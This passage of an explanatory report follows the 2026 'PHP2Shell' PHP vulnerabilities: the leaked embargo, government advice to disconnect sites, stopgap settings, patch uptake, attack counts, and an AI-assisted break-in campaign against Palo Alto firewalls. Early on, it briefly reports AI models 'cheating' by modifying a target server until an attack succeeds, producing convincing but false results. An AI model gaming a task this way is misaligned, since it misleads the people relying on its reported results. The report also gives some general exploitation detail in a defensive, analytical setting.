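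If that is accurate, a vague warning led to the discovery of a 9.2-rated flaw in one night. It took Calif, which began with no assurance that there was anything to find, about two days to get its first result. However, there are several reasons for caution:

- Lorenc was defending a disputed decision, and the ease of the discovery was part of the defence.
- Lorenc says that "some" of Chainguard's findings matched the original report. The model had therefore produced other findings too, and Chainguard learned which ones matched only when it saw the report. An attacker would have had to test them all.
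- Lorenc doesn't say whether Chainguard built its exploit before or after receiving the full details.
- The researcher's exact words aren't public. "Something is coming in PHP" reveals much less than "something is coming in how PHP handles memory".

Chainguard might also have found the flaw without the hint, if it had looked. OpenAI's staff and Wiz had independently reported it in August, before the leak, and Greig writes that Trail of Bits found the same flaws during its audits. The hint may have mattered mainly because it prompted Chainguard to search that night. Hints would still be dangerous in that case, since a public leak can prompt thousands of people to search at once.

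The events after the public leak are weaker evidence for this danger. From Tuesday evening, people posted what they presented as working exploits, some with screenshots. The Foundation examined several and found none that worked. Dusch told Barnes that several of the ones he checked succeeded only against a specially modified container and did nothing to the standard image from Docker Hub.

Dusch contrasted the posters with colleagues who use AI but still think for themselves, so he apparently believed that some of the posters had relied on a model without checking the result. This resembles the "cheating" that Kues had seen, in which a model that can't break into a normal server may change the server until the attack works. A screenshot of that result looks as convincing as one of an attack on a normal server.

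The Foundation says Calif's video sped up the development of exploits, but the examples it examined before the release failed, partly because finding a flaw is only the first step. In the advisory for CVE-2026-109618, which Decipher quotes, PHP's developers explain that an exploit's reliability depends on how PHP was built, which extensions it has and how it arranges its memory. A model might find the right flaw in an evening and still not produce an attack that works on a particular server.

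The public record can't rule out that somebody had a working exploit and kept it private, since both attackers and responsible researchers would have had good reason not to post one. Wiz had seen private exploits by 27 October, but PHP's corrected source code had been public for six days by then, so those exploits are weak evidence of what people could build from a rumour.

Dusch also said that building an exploit from a fix has become much quicker, even for someone who has only the compiled version. This seems likely, because a patch narrows the search far more than a rumour does. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release, which is consistent with Dusch's claim, although the publicity that day would have attracted attackers anyway.

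Amazon recorded the first attempt on Saturday, 17 October, three days before the numbers began to circulate. Whoever made it had either found a flaw without the public leak or heard about one while the embargo still seemed to be holding.

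## October 2026: governments and site operators respond

On the evening of 20 October, government agencies began advising people to disconnect PHP systems. The leak had happened a few hours earlier, and PHP had not yet released its fix.

### What the agencies advised

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, published one of the earliest warnings. *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) cites PHP's notice and one social media post each from watchTowr and Kevin Beaumont, and states that no technical details were public. CERT-EU told organisations to prepare to patch, and said those that couldn't patch immediately should "consider isolating internet-facing applications from public networks until a fix is available". No patch was available that evening, so read literally, this advice applied to every public website that ran PHP.

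Isolating a website is less drastic than switching it off. The bakery's host could block public access to the site while the owner kept using its order list over a private connection.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice before the release. The first version of its *Critical security issue affecting PHP* asked organisations to find their PHP systems, starting with those facing the internet, and watch them for malicious activity. It also asked them to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix immediately.

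Liz Lloyd, the minister responsible for cyber policy, told the House of Lords that the British government had acted before the flaws were publicly disclosed. The NCSC had also helped security companies prepare patches and other protections for their customers, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026), which relays reports by Sky News.

Two American agencies gave firmer advice on 21 October, after the fix was released. According to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026), CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws, but it still told organisations to take a system offline if they couldn't update it immediately or if it ran PHP 8.1 or older. In a statement the same day, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) recommended taking systems offline if an immediate update was not feasible, and replacing end-of-life PHP.

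| Agency and date | Advice for a system that can't be patched yet | Other advice |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-EU, 20 October | Consider isolating it from public networks | Find PHP applications and prepare to patch them |
| NCSC, before the release | Consider taking it offline | Find PHP systems and watch them for malicious activity |
| CISA, 21 October | Take it offline until you can patch or update it | List PHP systems, patch those facing the internet first, and look for PHP workers that start command shells or download tools |
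| NSA, 21 October | Take it offline until you have fully dealt with the risk | Replace end-of-life PHP and keep more detailed logs |
| NCSC, 21 October, after the release | Apply temporary protections, and consider going offline if you can't or if that would take too long | If you can neither update nor disconnect immediately, check for a break-in before you upgrade |

The main difference is between CISA's advice and the NCSC's second version, on what to do when there is no patched package to install. If the bakery's host was in that position on Wednesday night, the NCSC's advice allowed it to change some settings and keep the website running. CISA said a web application firewall might give some protection, but still wanted the system offline.

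CISA's advice on old versions was the hardest to follow. A site waiting for a package might be back online the next day, but one running PHP 7 might need months of work to move to a supported version. More than a third of PHP websites would have had to go offline if everyone had followed the advice.

The NSA also wrote that "servers running affected PHP versions are exploitable". This went beyond the public evidence, because the known attacks on PHP-FPM depended on the website's own code, but it was a sensible assumption for an administrator to make.

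The European Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, CERT-EU, Europol's cybercrime centre and the network of national response teams also issued a joint statement about the flaws (EconoTimes, *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services*, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia published warnings too, according to Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026).

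On 26 October, CISA followed its advice with an order by adding both flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Kelly (2026) reported in *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* that civilian federal agencies had until 29 October to patch. CISA could only encourage everyone else to do the same.

CISA's catalogue entry did not necessarily mean that attacks had succeeded. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked, CISA's spokesperson pointed to a rule under which "active exploitation" includes failed attempts. CISA declined to describe what it had seen. The headline of *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) nevertheless presents the entry as confirmation of successful attacks.

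### Which websites went offline

Thirty-two British government services were offline by Thursday 22 October, and four more were partly unavailable. Lloyd said most of the disruption came from precautions taken while staff installed updates. Oxfordshire County Council, Hillingdon Council and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official forecasts for the British economy, took down their websites. All three homepages were back by early Thursday afternoon, Xinhua reported, so these closures probably lasted about a day at most.

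France's interior ministry put all its websites into "preventive maintenance". Valtori, which runs IT services for the Finnish state, took the government's public network services offline. The operator of Valtiolle.fi, the Finnish government's job site, restricted its service on 21 October, as did Dutch authorities and the European Patent Office, according to EconoTimes. Greig's two articles also link to announcements by France's data protection regulator and by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways.

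Companies and other organisations did the same. Nintendo took services offline while it dealt with the flaws. Greig also links to posts from the Charité hospital in Berlin and from the OBS Project, which makes free software for recording and streaming video. Greig wrote on 21 October that "hundreds" of websites were offline. That is a tiny share of the sites running PHP, so the great majority evidently stayed online.

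The closures seem to have done most people little harm. A Downing Street spokesperson said that no large public-facing services had been affected. Someone who wanted Hillingdon's bin collection dates on Wednesday evening could look them up on Thursday. Closing a jobs website could do more harm, because an applicant might miss a deadline. None of the accounts includes a figure for such losses.

The closures also caused some confusion, because a website closed as a precaution looks much like one closed after a break-in. Ingham (2026) reported in *Minister says 32 government services offline over PHP security flaw* that Downing Street had to explain that the 32 services had not been hacked.

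### Temporary protections

Operators who couldn't patch had several ways to reduce the risk without closing their websites. Each blocked some attacks and missed others.

The most widely recommended measure was to switch off session upload progress, the feature that tracks how much of a file has arrived. When a customer sends the bakery a large photo, PHP can count the bytes received so that the page can draw a progress bar. *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* (Heaton, 2026) gives the setting, `session.upload_progress.enabled=0`. The operator has to put it in PHP's main configuration and restart PHP. The website's own script can't apply the setting, because PHP has already unpacked the upload by the time the script starts.

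Uploads still worked with upload tracking switched off, and only websites that relied on PHP's count lost their progress bars. Many sites measure progress in the visitor's browser instead. The setting blocked attacks through upload tracking but not others, including Wiz's attacks through the error backtrace and OPcache. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on 23 October PHP's developers recommended the same setting against a third flaw, which the emergency release had not fixed.

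Removing the memory limit helped only against CVE-2026-109618, and it also removed the protection against runaway scripts. A faulty page on one website could then use up the server's memory and take down every other site on the machine.

An operator could go further and turn off all file uploads, but then the bakery's customers couldn't send photos of cakes and its owner couldn't add pictures to the website. Even this wouldn't have blocked every attack, because PHP would still unpack the text fields in a form, and AndrewMohawk triggered CVE-2026-109618 with only an overlong field name.

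With a web application firewall, a website's owner might not have to do anything. Cloudflare's customers send their visitors' requests through its network, so it can add a rule once and apply it to many websites. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, said on 21 October that the company was already seeing attacks and had released stopgap protections. Greig describes these as helping "some customers".

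A firewall looks for requests that resemble a known attack. It might reject any form with a field name thousands of characters long, since the bakery's real forms have short ones. A rule this narrow would rarely block a real customer, but an attacker could get past it by using up memory in some other way. Rejecting every large upload would stop more attacks, but it would also block many legitimate uploads, such as photos of wedding cakes.

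A firewall also filters only the traffic that goes through it. If the bakery's server accepts connections directly from the internet too, an attacker who knows its address can bypass the firewall. A forgotten server that nobody put behind a firewall gets no protection.

Security companies also released detection rules (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). A detection rule alerts an administrator to a suspicious request or program but doesn't necessarily stop it. For example, CISA advised looking for PHP workers that start command shells. A worker on an ordinary website rarely needs to do this, so it is a good sign of an intruder, but it appears only after the attacker has got in.

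### Getting the fix onto a server

Organisations first had to find where they were running PHP. CISA warned that it is often a component of other software, so an organisation can run it without knowing. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the Swedish security firm Detectify, told Greig that people forget things such as an old marketing site, a hosting control panel or a device with PHP built in. Jardim said an organisation that knew where all its PHP was running faced "an afternoon of updates". Organisations that didn't know could spend much longer searching than updating.

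If PHP came inside another product, the customer usually had to wait for that product's maker to provide a fix. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat had published advisories by 22 October, Kovacs reported, and suppliers were still checking which of their products were affected. Some organisations knew PHP had released a fix but couldn't safely install it themselves in a sealed appliance.

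On an ordinary Linux server, the operator had to wait for a package from the distribution or another supplier, in some cases a volunteer, then install it and make sure the workers restarted. A worker loads PHP into memory when it starts, so replacing the files on disk doesn't change the copy it is running. Many packages restart the workers automatically. If that didn't happen, the bakery's host could have installed version 8.5.12 and still been answering visitors with 8.5.11. A site in a container needed a new image, and somebody had to replace the running container with it.

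The bakery's owner could do none of this on a typical hosting plan, but could ask the hosting company which PHP version the site ran and when the company would update it. Heaton advised businesses to have the update done the same day, not at the next scheduled maintenance.

Attackers could have broken into a site before its operator installed the fix. Amazon had recorded an early attempt, so it recommended that operators look for signs of a break-in from 17 October onwards. An intruder who had used PHP2Shell on the 18th might have left a hidden program behind, and an update on the 22nd would have fixed the vulnerabilities without removing it. This is probably why the NCSC wanted organisations that had stayed online without protection to look for such programs before they upgraded. Restarting the workers can also destroy evidence that exists only in their memory.

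### How quickly the fix spread

Censys, a company that scans the internet, had counted more than 10 million patched PHP services by 27 October, out of 42 million facing the internet, according to Greig. That means about 24 percent had the fix six days after its release.

That is slow for a flaw that had closed government websites, but the total includes services that couldn't install an official fix because their PHP was too old. If these services made up the same share of the total as PHP 5 and 7 did of websites in W3Techs' August survey, they would account for about 16 million of the 42 million, and the 10 million would be nearly 40 percent of the rest. This estimate is rough because W3Techs counts websites, while Censys counts services, which can each host many websites.

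Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* relies on the version number each server reports. It counts a service as patched when a scan finds it on a fixed version after an earlier scan found it on a vulnerable one. It therefore correctly treats a server as unpatched if the operator installed the update but forgot to restart PHP, since the old worker still reports the old version.

But a version number doesn't always show whether a server is patched. Some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, often add security fixes to the PHP version they already supply without adopting PHP's new version number, so a scanner may mistake a patched server for a vulnerable one. Many servers also hide their version, and Censys lets users choose whether to include those in its totals. The true share of patched services on 27 October could therefore have been somewhat higher than 24 percent.

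A hosting company can also protect many websites at once by updating a shared server, even if the sites' owners have never heard of PHP2Shell. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* (2026) found 59 million public WordPress sites and similar addresses on about 1 million IP addresses in June, an average of 59 on each. A few large hosts probably account for much of that.

### Servers too old for the fix

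Sites on PHP 8.1 or older had no ordinary release to install. Estimates of how many systems this left behind vary widely:

- Webb (2026), in *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix*, gives about 884,000 end-of-life hosts. Webb's article is on the website of a security vendor, Phoenix Security.
- W3Techs' August survey put 37.4 percent of PHP websites on versions 5 and 7. Sites on 8.0 and 8.1 would add to that.
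- Jardim estimated that roughly half of PHP websites ran versions too old for the official update.
- HackerTarget (2025) calculated that about 41 percent of all websites, with or without PHP, ran versions of PHP that no longer received security fixes. This was before support for 8.1 ended.
- In its study of WordPress, Censys found that more than 70 percent of the sites it could reach ran outdated PHP.

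The percentages are broadly consistent, given that they describe different groups of sites on different dates. Webb's figure of 884,000 hosts does not fit, because it would be only about 2 percent of the 42 million services that Censys tracks. One host may carry hundreds of websites, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Around half of PHP websites seems a reasonable estimate, and Webb's figure is probably far too low a count of the systems involved.

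Old software is common well beyond PHP. Trovato (2026) examined six widely used products on 44.3 million servers and found that at least 6 million ran an end-of-life version of one or more of them.

Owners of old sites often have a reason not to upgrade. A bakery, for example, might have paid a developer to build its ordering system in 2016. The system still takes orders every day, but its code may not work on PHP 8, and the developer may have moved on. The owner could pay for a rewrite, buy extended support from a company that repairs old versions, or, if the site ran PHP 7.4, find an engineer to compile PHP's source patch. Leaving the site alone costs much less, unless somebody breaks in.

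It was unclear whether PHP2Shell attacks worked on the oldest versions of PHP. However, many sites running those versions also had other known vulnerabilities, which strengthened the case for CISA's advice to disconnect those sites.

### Was it right to disconnect?

Governments had taken systems offline over software flaws before. In April 2014 the Canada Revenue Agency closed its online tax services for about five days because of Heartbleed, and found that someone had already stolen around 900 people's social insurance numbers. In December 2021 Quebec closed nearly 4,000 government websites while staff checked them for a flaw in Log4j, common logging software. In early 2024 CISA gave federal agencies 48 hours to disconnect two Ivanti products that attackers were already using to break into networks.

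The PHP warnings came unusually early. CERT-EU and the NCSC suggested disconnecting before there was a fix, when outsiders knew little more than that the flaws were serious.

Critics of the shutdowns had a good argument by the following week. Many websites that had closed for a day would probably have been fine if they had stayed open. Greig reported that companies had recorded thousands of attempts to use the flaws, but that experts played down the risk of mass attacks because no viable exploit was public. Jones wrote that the security community faced more scrutiny because its warnings had been slow to come true. Faster patching can't explain the delay, since about three-quarters of the services that Censys tracked did not appear to have the fix on 27 October.

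But the agencies couldn't have known that on 20 October. A researcher quoted in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) warned that "with AI, exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale". Jardim expected attackers to compare the old and new code as soon as the fix came out, and Greig reported that most attackers could build a working exploit with AI in under an hour. That proved too pessimistic, at least for attacks that worked on many different servers. Still, several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by Sunday 25 October, four days after the release.

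A temporary closure was also less harmful than a data theft. A council that closes its website overnight inconveniences some residents, but it can't take back copies an attacker has made of residents' records.

A short closure was therefore reasonable for a website that held sensitive data and that people could do without for a day. It was harder to justify for a service people needed urgently, especially one that ran on PHP-FPM behind a good filter. The NCSC's second version handled this best, because it let operators try temporary protections first and reserved disconnection for systems they couldn't protect in time.

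## October and November 2026: attacks on PHP servers

News reports used "attack" for three different things. A scan looks for servers that might be vulnerable. An attempt sends a server data meant to exploit a flaw. A break-in is an attempt that gets the server to run the attacker's commands. The bakery's owner loses nothing if a stranger's program checks which version of PHP the bakery's server runs, and a failed attempt usually does nothing worse than crash a worker. By the end of October 2026, companies had counted millions of attempts but only about 30 break-ins, several of them on decoys that researchers had set up to catch attackers.

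### The attempt on 17 October

Amazon's early record comes from MadPot, its network of honeypots, or decoy servers. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that the company had identified "a PHP2Shell exploitation attempt" there dating to 17 October. Some headlines, such as *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026), made this one attempt on a decoy sound like a campaign.

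Amazon probably recognised the attempt only later, when it knew what to look for and searched stored traffic. If anyone had reported the attempt at the time, PHP would have had grounds to release the fix early.

The attempt could have come from a leak by someone under the embargo. It came on a Saturday, and Chainguard says one of the original researchers had given it a hint the day before. If one person passed on a hint that week, others may have too. The sender may not have been a criminal. Someone at a security company might have been testing an exploit or a new filter, though it would be odd to test it on a stranger's server.

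Independent discovery is also plausible. Three companies had managed it in August with models that were mostly available to anyone, and an attacker could have done the same by October. The timing of the attempt, just as details were spreading among software distributors, would then be a coincidence.

Amazon may also have misread the traffic. Attacks on PHP's memory limit involve very large requests, but so do broken upload scripts and crude attempts to overload a website. OffSeq, a security firm, monitored its own decoys from 20 to 22 October and sorted the requests into two groups. Those aimed at a specific PHP feature began at 16:21 UTC on 21 October, more than two hours after the fix came out. Those that only put pressure on memory began about 16 hours before the fix, and it is unclear how many of these early requests, if any, were PHP2Shell attempts.

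A leak or a hint seems the most likely explanation because of the timing, but the evidence is limited. A mistake by Amazon seems less likely because the company has a lot of experience with this kind of traffic.

OpenAI had said that, to its knowledge, AI found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's record doesn't contradict this, because Calif and OpenAI had reported the problem 67 days earlier. Only evidence of an attack from before August would disprove the statement, and nobody appears to have produced any. But OpenAI was right to add "to its knowledge", because decoys only detect attackers who target them.

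Defenders found the vulnerabilities first, but that did not keep them ahead of attackers. On 17 October the bakery's hosting company still had no patch to install, and it would not get one until 21 October. Only people under the embargo and customers of companies that had already prepared filters could have protected themselves.

### Millions of attempts, few successes

*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before PHP released the fix. OffSeq saw its first on the evening of 20 October, about seven hours after the CVE numbers began to circulate and two hours after Calif mistakenly published its exploit video.

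GreyNoise, a company that uses decoys to track scanning across the internet, recorded its first related activity at 08:36 UTC on 21 October. It was a scan labelled with one of the CVE numbers, which had been public since the previous afternoon. Chainguard had published its early fix 55 minutes before the scan, but whoever sent the scan didn't need anything from Chainguard's images.

The number of attempts then grew quickly. On the evening of the release, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) described reports of attempts but no evidence of how many, if any, had succeeded. By the next day, Cloudflare was counting millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had still not seen an attempt succeed. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity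 agency.

On 22 October, Poireault (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* of "large-scale evidence of exploitation". This must have meant attempted exploitation, given what officials were saying that day. A day later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* that attempts had risen hugely, with "limited success" for the attackers.

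The first publicly reported successful attack on an ordinary web server was against a decoy. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) describes the attack, which security researcher Adel Karimi captured. The decoy ran PHP 8.4.26, the last version of PHP 8.4 before the fix, under mod_php. The attacker first got the server to reveal part of its memory and then apparently ran code on it.

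GreyNoise recorded the first two break-ins on its own decoys on 28 October, 88 minutes apart and both from one address at a German hosting company. The attacker made the decoy contact the attacker's address and then pause, which looks more like a test than a theft. By the following day GreyNoise had seen at least six break-ins, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). GreyNoise's tracker counts only break-ins on its decoys, so these were probably not six victims.

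| Date in October 2026 | Who measured | Scans and attempts | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Amazon, on decoys | One attempt | None reported |
| 20 to 22 | OffSeq, on decoys | Attempts from nine addresses | None possible, because the decoys only imitate a server |
| By 22 | Cloudflare, on traffic to its customers' websites | Millions of attempts | None known to German, Dutch or Japanese officials |
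| Reported on 26 | Adel Karimi, on decoys | No count | One, on a decoy |
| 21 to 28 | GreyNoise, on decoys | 209,276 attempts and 30,163 scans from 414 addresses | Two, both on decoys |
| By 29 | GreyNoise | No new count | At least six, probably all on decoys |

The counts measure different things, so they shouldn't be added up or compared directly. Cloudflare handles traffic for many real websites. One person with a program that tries every site on a list can make a million attempts in a day. The figures in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) average about 578 scans and attempts per address. They start on 21 October, so they can't confirm or contradict Amazon's record from the 17th.

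GreyNoise's figures also suggest that the first wave was fading by 28 October. An average of about 27 new addresses appeared every 12 hours over the whole period, but only three appeared in the last 12 hours.

Little is known about who sent most of this traffic. Many of the addresses that GreyNoise suggested blocking belonged to hosting companies or to the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The addresses were in Germany, Japan, Finland, India, the United States and many other countries. Such an address shows where somebody rented a server but not who rented it. GreyNoise left out senders it knew to be harmless, but it would still have counted a curious student trying out an exploit as an attacker.

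### How attackers got into Palo Alto Networks firewalls

Evidence about who was responsible exists for only one set of break-ins, which were on firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks. A firewall controls what traffic passes between an organisation's internal network and the internet. Administrators set the rules for this on web pages that the firewall itself serves using PHP, so a firewall can have the same flaws as the bakery's website.

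Only administrators need to reach the pages, so an organisation can keep them off the public internet. Many organisations don't, perhaps so that administrators can manage a firewall from home or another office.

On 28 October Palo Alto updated its advisory to warn of "active exploitation" against management interfaces exposed to the internet. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) quotes the advisory at length. The flaws affected versions 10.2, 11.1, 11.2, 12.1 and 12.2 of PAN-OS, the software that runs Palo Alto's firewalls, and firewalls were vulnerable without any unusual settings. The ports that carry ordinary traffic were at risk only if an administrator had enabled management through them.

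Palo Alto listed 20 corrected versions, but on 29 October, more than a week after PHP's fix, it had not yet released six of them. It advised customers who did not yet have a corrected version to send management traffic through one of the firewall's ordinary ports, presumably so that the firewall could filter it.

#### How many devices

The fullest account of the break-ins is Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026). Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, found the attacker's files on 25 October, including target lists, logs and about 40 scripts for use after a break-in. It published its report the next day without naming the maker of the firewalls. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that Palo Alto later confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls.

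The attackers searched FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices, and found about 19,000 firewalls. They cut the list to about 5,000, then kept only devices in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They also removed versions their exploit couldn't handle, which left 240 targets. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, and the attackers took full control of 25 devices, about one in ten.

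Other accounts give slightly different numbers. Kfir Fleischer, who leads Dream's research, told Greig that the attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, two of them linked to the US government. Dream's report puts the total at 25 servers, three of them in a government-affiliated environment. Jones writes of 25 "firewall and management servers", so both sets of numbers would be right if one of the 25 was a management server on the government-affiliated network.

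#### Whether the PHP flaws were enough

PHP2Shell let the attackers run commands on a firewall, but only from an account with few permissions, which Fleischer says wasn't enough for full control. They gained full control with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that turns limited access into administrator access.

Needing a second flaw did little to slow the attackers. *Palo Alto Patches Fragnesia Kernel Bug That Let Hackers Root Its Firewalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher disclosed Fragnesia in May and that code for exploiting it is public. Dream says the whole process, from first contact to lasting administrator access, took under 15 minutes per device.

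CISA added Fragnesia to its list of exploited flaws on 28 October and gave federal agencies until the 31st to apply fixes. Palo Alto didn't release its fix for Fragnesia until 24 November. The PHP fix reduced the risk in the meantime, because it stopped outsiders from getting into the firewall through PHP. But anyone who found another way in during those weeks could still have used Fragnesia to complete the attack.

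#### What the victims lost

On 22 of the firewalls, the attackers installed a backdoor and did nothing more. The firewalls' owners may have seen no sign of trouble, and installing Palo Alto's update would not necessarily have removed the backdoor.

The attackers went much further with the two firewalls linked to the US government, both of which belonged to the same organisation. One firewall crashed and never came back online. The attackers stole account credentials, private keys, details of the internal network's layout, and a full list of users and groups from Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage staff accounts. Dream couldn't establish the full extent of the damage, but thought the attackers probably still had access.

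Dream didn't name the organisation or explain how it was connected to the government. It saw a "clear-cut focus" on government targets, which doesn't quite match Fleischer's description. Fleischer said the attackers ran their exploit against every suitable target in the four countries, noticed that two of the firewalls they had broken into were government-related, and then concentrated on those. They may still have been interested in government targets from the start.

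#### Who did it, and with what help from AI

Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese actor because the files contained Chinese text and the attackers used Chinese hacking tools and AI models. None of this is conclusive, since people elsewhere can use the same tools and plant Chinese text. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Expel, also thought the report described a known Chinese group that attacks firewalls, routers and similar devices. Jones calls the attacker a "suspected China-nexus actor", which seems about right.

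The attackers had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and an AI hacking tool set up to use two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but it sees the scripts' consistent style as a sign of AI help. It also says the operation doesn't look fully autonomous. The attacks were therefore probably "AI-assisted", as news reports call them, but how much AI contributed is unclear.

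The attackers used their own exploit, not a copy of a public one. Dream's timeline of the operation begins on 8 October with "setup", 12 days before the leak and nine days before the attempt that Amazon recorded. If the attackers were already working on PHP2Shell by then, either the embargo had failed much earlier than anyone has admitted or they had found the flaws themselves. But the setup may just as well have been renting servers and installing general hacking tools. Two days were probably enough for a capable group with AI models to get from PHP's published fix to the first break-ins, since Calif had built a comparable attack chain in under an hour that August.

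If the earlier date of 8 October is right, it is still consistent with OpenAI's statement, because it is 58 days after the first reports to PHP. But attackers would have been able to use the flaws for nearly two weeks before PHP users had a fix.

The case also shows that attacks could work on versions that PHP no longer supports. According to Dream, the newer firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30 and the older ones 7.4.33, both long past the end of support. The attackers took over devices running 8.0 and had run commands on 7.4 in their own lab. The evidence for PHP 5 remains weak.

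### The "new" attack in November

On 4 November, Ferreira wrote in a headline that a "new PHP2Shell chained exploit ravages servers". This was probably the October campaign, which The Hacker News had covered the week before in *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Dream's own headline also uses the word "chained". Three weeks later, Arghire (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*, still gave the total as 25 servers. A separate campaign in early November would probably have raised that total.

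"Ravages" is also a strong word for 25 devices, however serious the damage was to one of their owners.

### Why there weren't more victims

Governments had closed websites because they feared mass break-ins within hours. By 27 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers were exploiting the vulnerabilities, but not on that scale. By 30 October, attackers had not broken into any WordPress site, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026), although more than 22.6 million PHP installations on the internet were still potentially affected.

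The best explanation is that the exploits were hard to build for more than one kind of server. In July, attackers had broken into WordPress sites within days of the wp2shell fix. That attack used logic errors in WordPress, so it worked the same way on every site running an affected version. A PHP2Shell exploit has to fit each server's memory layout, so one that takes over one server might only crash a worker process on another.

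Firewalls are different because any two Palo Alto firewalls on the same version of PAN-OS have the same copy of PHP. The attackers could therefore perfect their exploit on a firewall in their own lab and expect it to work on others. They still had to adapt it to different versions, and had fully tested only one of their 11 sets of adjustments. If Fleischer is right that they attacked everything on their list, they failed on about nine targets in ten, though some of those may have been patched or offline by then.

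How each server ran PHP probably mattered too. Karimi's decoy used mod_php, and GreyNoise's decoys seem to have used it as well, since its records show Apache itself starting the attacker's commands. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that mod_php was the easier target. Many WordPress sites run on PHP-FPM instead.

It is harder to tell how much the filters helped. Cloudflare recorded millions of attempts, but that count doesn't show how many would have worked on an unprotected site. GreyNoise's decoys, at least some of which ran vulnerable PHP, offer a rough comparison. GreyNoise recorded no success until 28 October, a week after the attempts began. If the vulnerable decoys were there from the start, most of the early exploits would have failed even without a filter.

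Fast patching is only part of the explanation, since about a quarter of PHP services appeared to have the fix by 27 October. It may have protected some of the most attractive targets, because large hosting companies with their own engineers could update first. Websites that had gone offline for a day or two also avoided the first wave of attacks.

There may also have been more break-ins than the 25 counted. Dream learned of those devices from the attacker's files, not from the victims, and a more careful attacker wouldn't have left the files where researchers could find them. Anyone with a reliable private exploit also has good reason to use it sparingly, because each use risks exposing it.

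Several experts told Greig they expected future PHP2Shell attacks to look like the one on the firewalls, with exploits tailored to a single product. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warned that attackers could search for many other kinds of device in the same way, and urged owners to replace any that manufacturers no longer supported. A camera or door controller that no longer gets updates may stay vulnerable for as long as it is plugged in.

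## 23 October to 19 November 2026: an incomplete fix and more critical flaws

Four weeks after the emergency release, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws. One was a gap in the October fix, and most of the others were close to code that the October attacks had used.

### Why a fix draws people to the same code

Until 21 October, only people under the embargo could review PHP's fix. It added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman. Once PHP released it, anyone could compare the old code with the new.

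An attacker looks there for a way into unpatched servers, while a researcher may be more interested in whether the developers repaired every affected place and whether they made the same mistake elsewhere. Such mistakes are often repeated, because programmers who work on the same code tend to share assumptions. Wiz's researchers had also said publicly that PHP contained other variants of the pattern, which gave people a good reason to look for them.

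Some had started before the release. During the rumours, AndrewMohawk read the upload-progress code, looking for a way for operators to protect themselves, and first guessed that PHP kept two addresses there after releasing the data they pointed to. That was wrong, because other parts of PHP were still using the data, so PHP had not released it. But the guess was close to how CVE-2026-109619 works. If many skilled people test guesses like this on the same few files, some will probably find flaws that nobody has reported.

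### The flaw that had to wait

PHP published a short advisory on CVE-2026-115560 on 23 October, two days after the emergency release. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, groups it with the first two flaws, but it works differently and doesn't involve a memory fault.

The flaw is in PHP's sessions, which let a website remember a visitor from one page to the next. Between requests, PHP stores each session as text in one of three formats. The `php` format uses a vertical bar to separate a name from its value, but the bar has no special meaning in the other two, `php_binary` and `php_serialize`.

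Suppose the bakery's server stores sessions in the `php_serialize` format, and someone uploads a photo with a vertical bar (`|`) in its file name. Before the site's script starts, PHP saves the upload's progress, including the file name, in the session. If the script then switches to the `php` format and opens the session, PHP treats the text after the bar as a stored value. An attacker can write that text so that PHP builds an object from it.

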